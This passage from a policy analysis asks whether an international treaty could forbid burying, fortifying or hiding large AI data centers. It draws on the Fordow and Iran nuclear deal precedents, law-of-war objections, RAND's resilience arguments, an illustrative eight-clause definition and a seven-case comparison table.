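Even the stricter rule could miss a site like Fordow. Satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran said it had prepared several protected centers for various organizations and assigned this one to the nuclear program only in 2007. If that is true, Iran had no enrichment plant to declare when it began to dig. A government could dig a tunnel for no stated purpose and decide years later to put AI chips in it. The treaty would have to forbid putting the chips there,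 or require states to declare large protected spaces that could supply enough power and cooling for a covered site.

Iran and six world powers took the first approach in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), usually called the Iran nuclear deal. It left the tunnels intact and restricted what Iran could do in them. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium or keep nuclear material at Fordow for 15 years. It also agreed to turn the plant into a research center and apply the early-declaration rule in full. It could leave 1,044 centrifuges in one wing, some producing isotopes other than uranium and the rest idle. Inspectors would monitor the storage of the other centrifuges.

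The equivalent for AI would be a limit on the total number of AI chips in any buried hall. A bank could still keep its records in a mine, and Norway could keep its university supercomputer underground if the limit were high enough. Inspectors could check for chips more easily than they could check what the chips were doing.

The deal also shows how quickly a state can reverse a restriction when the building and machines remain. The United States withdrew in 2018, and in November 2019 Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow with centrifuges the deal had let it keep there. AI chips are easier to move than centrifuges; Yandex relocated three supercomputers within weeks. So an empty buried hall would be reassuring only if it also lacked the power and cooling for a large cluster.

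In June 2025 six American B-2 bombers dropped twelve large bunker-busting bombs on the buried plant at Fordow, according to the encyclopedia entry *Fordow Uranium Enrichment Plant*. The head of the IAEA said the plant had suffered significant damage, and two outside experts judged it "likely destroyed". Only the United States has those bombs and the aircraft to carry them. In a standoff with China, it might therefore still be able to hit a buried Chinese site with conventional weapons, while a buried American site would be much safer from a conventional Chinese attack. China would therefore gain more from a ban on burial, and the United States might ask for something in return.

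### The law-of-war objection

Article 58 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states at war to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. They must move civilians and civilian objects away from military targets, avoid placing military targets in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. A commercial data center is normally a civilian object, so a treaty that forbade its owner to strengthen the roof would seem to forbid the kind of precaution the protocol requires. The owner could hardly do that work after a war had begun.

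China is a party to the protocol. The United States has signed but not ratified it, although the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the main duties in Article 58 binding on all states as customary law.

Supporters of a limit can reply that Article 58 applies only "to the maximum extent feasible" and prescribes no particular structure. States could protect civilians by copying hospital and bank data to other regions, which Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist Jones interviewed, calls the cheapest way to protect data. They could also keep fire protection, guards and drone defenses. On this reading, the article supports one part of the limit, because a government that puts a military AI project inside a commercial data center exposes the other customers to attack.

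This answer works well for a narrow limit but is weak for a broad one. It also works better for data than for people, since a second copy of a database doesn't protect the engineers in the building or the families next door. This is another reason to keep large AI sites away from cities and to move essential civilian services out of those sites.

The objection also raises a difficulty for MAIM as a whole. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilian objects, and a data center becomes a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data center where a company is trying to build superintelligence might not meet that test, and in peacetime a missile strike on it would first have to be lawful under the United Nations Charter's rules on force. A limit on hardening would not make such a strike legal. The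 parties could say so in the text, but some would then question why they had agreed to leave the site exposed.

### RAND's case for resilience

Some strategists think that protected AI sites would make war less likely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, without trying to win or slow the race.

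Their RAND colleague Michael Mazarr makes a related argument in more detail in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He contends that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence worked during the Cold War because each side could retaliate after a first strike, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM would instead keep both sides permanently ready to strike, based on uncertain intelligence about software. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to back up the promise by hardening, dispersing, defending and hiding AI sites.

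Mazarr also doubts that the threat behind MAIM is credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, a limit on hardening would give up real protection to preserve a form of attack that neither country can carry out. Supporters of MAIM could answer that a rival needs to disable only the leading project, which may depend on a handful of sites. That answer gets weaker as developers learn to train models across distant campuses.

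Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger reply to the nuclear analogy. Protected missiles let a state retaliate but do not by themselves let it disarm its rival, whereas a protected AI project might eventually produce a means of doing so. Hardening would then protect an attempt to end the balance, and a rival that expected to lose the ability to stop the project might strike before the hardening was complete.

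The disagreement is largely about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress in some fields long before others, so that no single step gives one country complete dominance. In that case, a preventive attack would gain little, and protecting data centers would be sensible. MAIM's supporters fear a sudden jump through automated research. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes it somewhat harder to rely on a smooth transition, but it is still far from the tenfold speedup that MAIM's supporters describe.

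Mazarr's case is much better for hardening than for concealment. His plan also calls for the best possible intelligence on China's AI programs, because knowledge reduces the fear of a surprise. If the United States hides its sites, China can do the same, and both governments will know less. The SALT II negotiators avoided this problem by letting each side strengthen its missile silos but not hide them. An AI treaty on that model would ban concealment but allow hardening. Rivals could count the fortified sites, which fits Mazarr's emphasis on reassurance, but they couldn't disable them, as MAIM requires.

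## Would a combined definition work better?

A combined definition would work better than any single test, mainly because its mistakes do less harm. In the seven cases compared below, it makes as many errors as a plain capacity threshold. But one of its errors is a false alarm that puts little burden on a cloud company, whereas the capacity threshold misses a project with more than 900,000 H100-equivalents.

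The closest thing to a published definition is in MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which asks whether states could agree to prohibit data centers in bunkers or on submarines. It doesn't specify which data centers or how deep a bunker has to be. Taken literally, the prohibition would cover Iron Mountain's storage site in Pennsylvania and Norway's university supercomputer.

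### An illustrative definition

The eight clauses below are the author's own construction. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. The parties presume that a site is covered if its power and cooling equipment could run more than 50,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips without major rebuilding. The presumption applies from the day the builder seeks a permit.
2. Sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents each count as one site if the same company or government can decide what their AI chips do, whether it owns or leases them.
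3. An owner can earn an exemption by showing inspectors that a site could not help to train a leading model, and that changing this would take at least four months of physical work. The owner must obtain the exemption before adding any forbidden feature.
4. A covered site may not have more than five meters of rock, soil and concrete above its AI chips, or new interceptors that can stop ballistic missiles. Nobody may hide its location, operator, outer dimensions, depth, planned computing load or chip count from the other parties. All other protection remains legal, including drone defenses and backup sites.
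5. Each party gives the others a confidential list of all its sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, and updates it every 90 days.
6. Splitting a site, or changing its name, owner, tenant or declared purpose, does not end its coverage. Only the commission in clause 8 can remove a site from the list.
7. The parties review the thresholds every year and publish them five years ahead. If a lower threshold brings in an existing site, its owner has two years to comply and may do so by removing AI chips.
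8. A commission of all the parties rules on disputes within 30 days. Work on a disputed feature stops until it rules.

Published drafts of AI agreements contain versions of most of these parts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a capacity threshold, a rule for adding up chips, a register, a ban on splitting and an emergency procedure for changing thresholds. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* adds regular reviews and deadlines for disputes. Both forbid deliberate concealment, but neither limits burial or air defenses or lets an owner earn an exemption for a large site.

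### Presumption and exemption

Clause 1 puts the burden of proof on the owner, who knows much more about the site than a rival government does. The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models itself. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if there is new evidence, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

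Clause 3 requires the exemption to come before construction because correcting a mistake about a finished building could mean demolishing it. The Commission doesn't face this problem when it corrects a mistake about a model.

The four-month condition addresses the problem of the Krasnoyarsk radar, whose owner could have quickly reversed any restriction on its use. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). A state that broke its promise would therefore get a working site no sooner than if it had started from nothing. The site would still be fortified, so the state's rivals would have to use those months to block deliveries of equipment or abandon their own restraint. A restriction set in software would not meet the condition, but leaving out power and cooling equipment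 probably would.

Inspectors could already check physical restrictions like these. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site inspections as currently deployable, though they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

An exemption based on what the chips are doing would have to wait. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that would require special monitoring hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues consider it possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the trusted data center because any of the companies that make its chips could have built in a hidden weakness, and ruling this out might take years of joint work.

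*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a newer proposal, would put less equipment inside the data center. The inspecting side would record a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving the facility, and could later ask the owner to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The method could reveal undeclared work, but the parties would still have to agree on which declared work is harmless.

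### The list, revisions and disputes

A list of named sites would spare most operators from interpreting the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly named the warships its parties had to scrap, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty came with a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams. MIRI's agreement requires a first register within 120 days, including the chips' serial numbers where available, and an update at least every 90 days. It also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. A limit on hardening could omit the serial numbers, but it would need the notice of moves because supercomputers can be moved quickly, as Yandex showed by relocating three within weeks.

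The list should not replace the definition. If only listed sites were covered, a government could exempt a site by leaving it off.

Under clause 6, a listed site stays covered whatever the reason for a change, so no one has to prove a motive for relabeling. By contrast, the ban on splitting in MIRI's agreement applies to changes made "to evade" its rules, and a government could always claim another reason.

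The tentative draft provides for a review conference every three years, which would be too slow here. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, by the first conference a site with about 1,850 H100-equivalents could do what required 50,000 when the treaty began. An annual review would limit the change between decisions to a factor of three.

A treaty with a fixed term would be simple, and Finke notes that it has good precedent. But developers who expected it to lapse could prepare in advance. Under a limit on hardening, they could dig a hall and leave it empty until the treaty ended. An unlimited term with a long notice period for withdrawal would be safer. Finke recommends four months' notice for a limit on training, so that members can respond quickly if an outsider starts to catch up. The 12 months' notice in the tentative draft would suit a limit on hardening better, because rivals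 need warning while a site is still exposed.

The tentative draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the complaining party can ask the treaty's 15-member council for a surprise inspection, which requires a majority vote. MIRI's later agreement requires consensus on its council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The commission in clause 8 should not give its members that veto. Both drafts give a government 24 hours to open the site, which does little harm in the case of hardening because nobody can dig out a bunker in a day.

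The commission would find the 30-day deadline hard to meet, but a dispute as long as the one over Krasnoyarsk would outlast the construction of any data center. The deadline also has a drawback for builders, because even a groundless complaint could delay work on a roof for a month.

### Seven cases

The comparison uses these four rules:

- Capacity alone covers any single site that could run more than 50,000 H100-equivalents.
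- Power alone covers any single site with a computing load of at least 100 megawatts.
- Declared training covers any site whose owner says it trains frontier models.
- The combined rule is the illustrative definition above.

A site should be covered if it could contribute substantially to a frontier project and if hardening or hiding it would make that project much harder to stop. The cloud region in the table is one of five that a single company runs, and it mostly contains ordinary servers in halls that could not cool many more AI chips. The owners of the mixed site, the base campus and the twenty linked sites describe their facilities as cloud services. A government uses the hidden site for a secret AI project. "Missed" and "wrongly covered" mark the errors.

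| Case | Assumed size (H100-equivalents) | Should be covered? | Capacity alone | Power alone | Declared training | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt AI campus | 1,000 MW; 920,000 | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Commercial cloud region | Three data centers, each 120 MW and 12,000 | No | Not covered | Wrongly covered | Not covered | Wrongly covered unless exempt |
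| Mixed training and cloud site | 150 MW; 100,000 | Yes | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Underground colocation center | 15 MW; 2,000 | No | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Commercial campus on a military base | 80 MW; 90,000 | Yes | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Twenty linked 50-megawatt sites | 46,000 each | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered |
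| Hidden site | 9,000 | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A definition based on power alone gives four wrong results. It wrongly covers the cloud region because it counts electricity for ordinary servers, and it misses the base campus because newer chips fit a lot of computing into 80 megawatts. It also misses the twenty sites, which each draw half the threshold power, and the hidden site, which draws far less than the threshold. A definition based on declared training also gives four wrong results, all of them missed facilities, because it relies on owners to describe their sites fully and honestly.

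A definition based on capacity alone makes only two errors, but one is missing the twenty linked sites. That result depends on how many chips are assumed per megawatt. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 500,000 per gigawatt, while figures in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) imply about 350,000. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, a 50-megawatt site would have 62,500 H100-equivalents under the first estimate and about 44,000 under the second. Under the first estimate, capacity alone would cover all twenty sites, but the builder could still escape the limit by splitting the same project across 26 sites.

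The combined rule wrongly covers the cloud region because the company has 180,000 H100-equivalents across its five regions and could stop renting them out and use them for one project. The company could limit the connections between groups of chips and apply for an exemption, but customers who rent chips to train their own models would object, so it would probably accept coverage instead. In most countries, coverage would involve little more than some paperwork, because the company has no plans for a bunker or missile interceptors.

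The underground colocation center causes no errors because it is small. If a developer with large clusters elsewhere wanted to install 10,000 H100-equivalents there, clause 2 would add them to the developer's total, and the developer would have to put them above ground, though the other tenants could stay.

The base campus is covered whether or not its tenants do secret work, but secret work would make its chip count awkward to check. MIRI's agreement allows sensitive facilities to use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access, and a similar provision could help here.

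None of the four rules covers the hidden site. At the training speeds assumed earlier, the site would take almost nine years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, so it is not an immediate threat on its own. But if algorithms keep improving threefold each year, in three years it could train an equally capable model in about four months. A government could also build several such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips may be unaccounted for, enough for more than a hundred sites of this size.

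### Whose sites count?

The eight clauses do not settle which country is responsible for a site. A party could be responsible for the sites on its territory, those its companies own, or those its companies control. These can be very different sets of sites, as the American-backed campus in Abu Dhabi shows. Suppose the United States and China join the agreement, but the UAE and Iran do not.

If the definition depends only on territory, the campus is outside the agreement. American companies could build their largest clusters underground in the Gulf, and China would have no grounds for complaint.

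Ownership is an unstable way to decide which country a facility belongs to. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that G42, the Emirati company leading the project, owns data centers through its Khazna business. Another G42 business, Core42, operates AI chips in those data centers and in other countries, including the United States. Microsoft is G42's largest customer and has a $1.5 billion stake and a board seat. A treaty based on majority ownership would count all of these operations as Emirati. But the UAE has reportedly promised to turn G42 into an American company with mainly American shareholders, according to Just Security. The campus could then count as American even if its chips, staff and customers stayed the same.

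Control is the best of the three tests. The two governments said when they announced the campus that American companies would operate its data centers and that the computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and approved providers (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). On that description, American companies would decide how most of the chips are used, so the United States would be responsible for them. Any chips that Chinese customers leased there would count toward China's total.

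A treaty should define coverage by territory as well as control, so that chips Core42 operates in the United States are also covered. MIRI's agreement applies within each party's "borders and jurisdictions", which could mean territory or control. Its notes on restricted research are clearer. In their example, a company in one country has an employee in a second country who remotely operates chips in a third, and each government would be responsible for its part.

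Even so, the United States cannot order the UAE to leave a hillside undisturbed. Export licenses used to give it some leverage. The Emirati ambassador in Washington promised regular audits and "active oversight by both nations' governments" (Al Otaiba, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). In July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on chip exports to the UAE, and the security conditions attached to earlier licenses do not apply to new sales. The United States could still bar its own companies from operating AI chips at any foreign site with a forbidden feature. The UAE would then have to choose between fortifying the campus and keeping its American operators.

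MIRI's agreement would go further and, by default, bar the sale of AI chips to any country that has not joined. This would give the UAE a strong reason to join, but the United States would have to reverse the policy it adopted in July.

Iran makes the choice much harder. The limit is meant to keep the campus vulnerable to China, but it would also leave the campus vulnerable to Iran, a neighbor that has signed no agreement and has already threatened to attack it. Allowing only interceptors that work against shorter-range missiles, as American and Russian negotiators tried to do in 1997, might not solve this. Western China is less than 3,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, within the 3,500-kilometer cutoff they used, so the same interceptors might stop Chinese missiles too.

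A better compromise would let a site have missile interceptors while a country outside the agreement is attacking its host, but would not let it go underground. The host can remove interceptors when the war ends, whereas a hall inside a mountain is permanent. China would lose some ability to disable the campus in the meantime, and the campus's owners would still bear some of the risk. Just Security assumes that war insurance would cost 0.5% of capital spending a year, which is $150 million for the $30 billion first phase that The Straits Times describes. It expects returns in the UAE to fall below those in the United States if there is a six-month delay and construction costs, excluding computer equipment, rise by 10%.

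### What would closing the remaining gaps cost?

The hidden site is not covered partly because clauses 2 and 5 apply only to facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. Lowering that minimum to 1,000 would make the site illegal but no easier to find. It would also greatly increase the number of ordinary buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide exceed 1 megawatt. Many have no AI chips, but their owners might have to prove it. Tracking chips from the factory would burden these owners less, though it would not find chips that are already missing.

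The exemption leaves another gap, because an exempt site could still run thousands of AI researchers. The simplest solution would be to abolish the exemption for sites above 50,000 H100-equivalents. Most operators would lose very little, since few want to bury a site that large, and the parties would avoid a lot of difficult inspection. The main losers would be operators in threatened countries, who have the best reasons to want protection.

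Restricting dispersal would be far more expensive. The combined rule lets the builder of the twenty linked sites keep them spread out. MIRI's agreement forbids a party to spread its AI chips over so many places that others cannot monitor them all, and a limit on hardening could similarly cap the number of large sites one company controls. A cloud company might then have to close whole regions, which would leave its customers fewer places to go after an attack like Iran's on Amazon.
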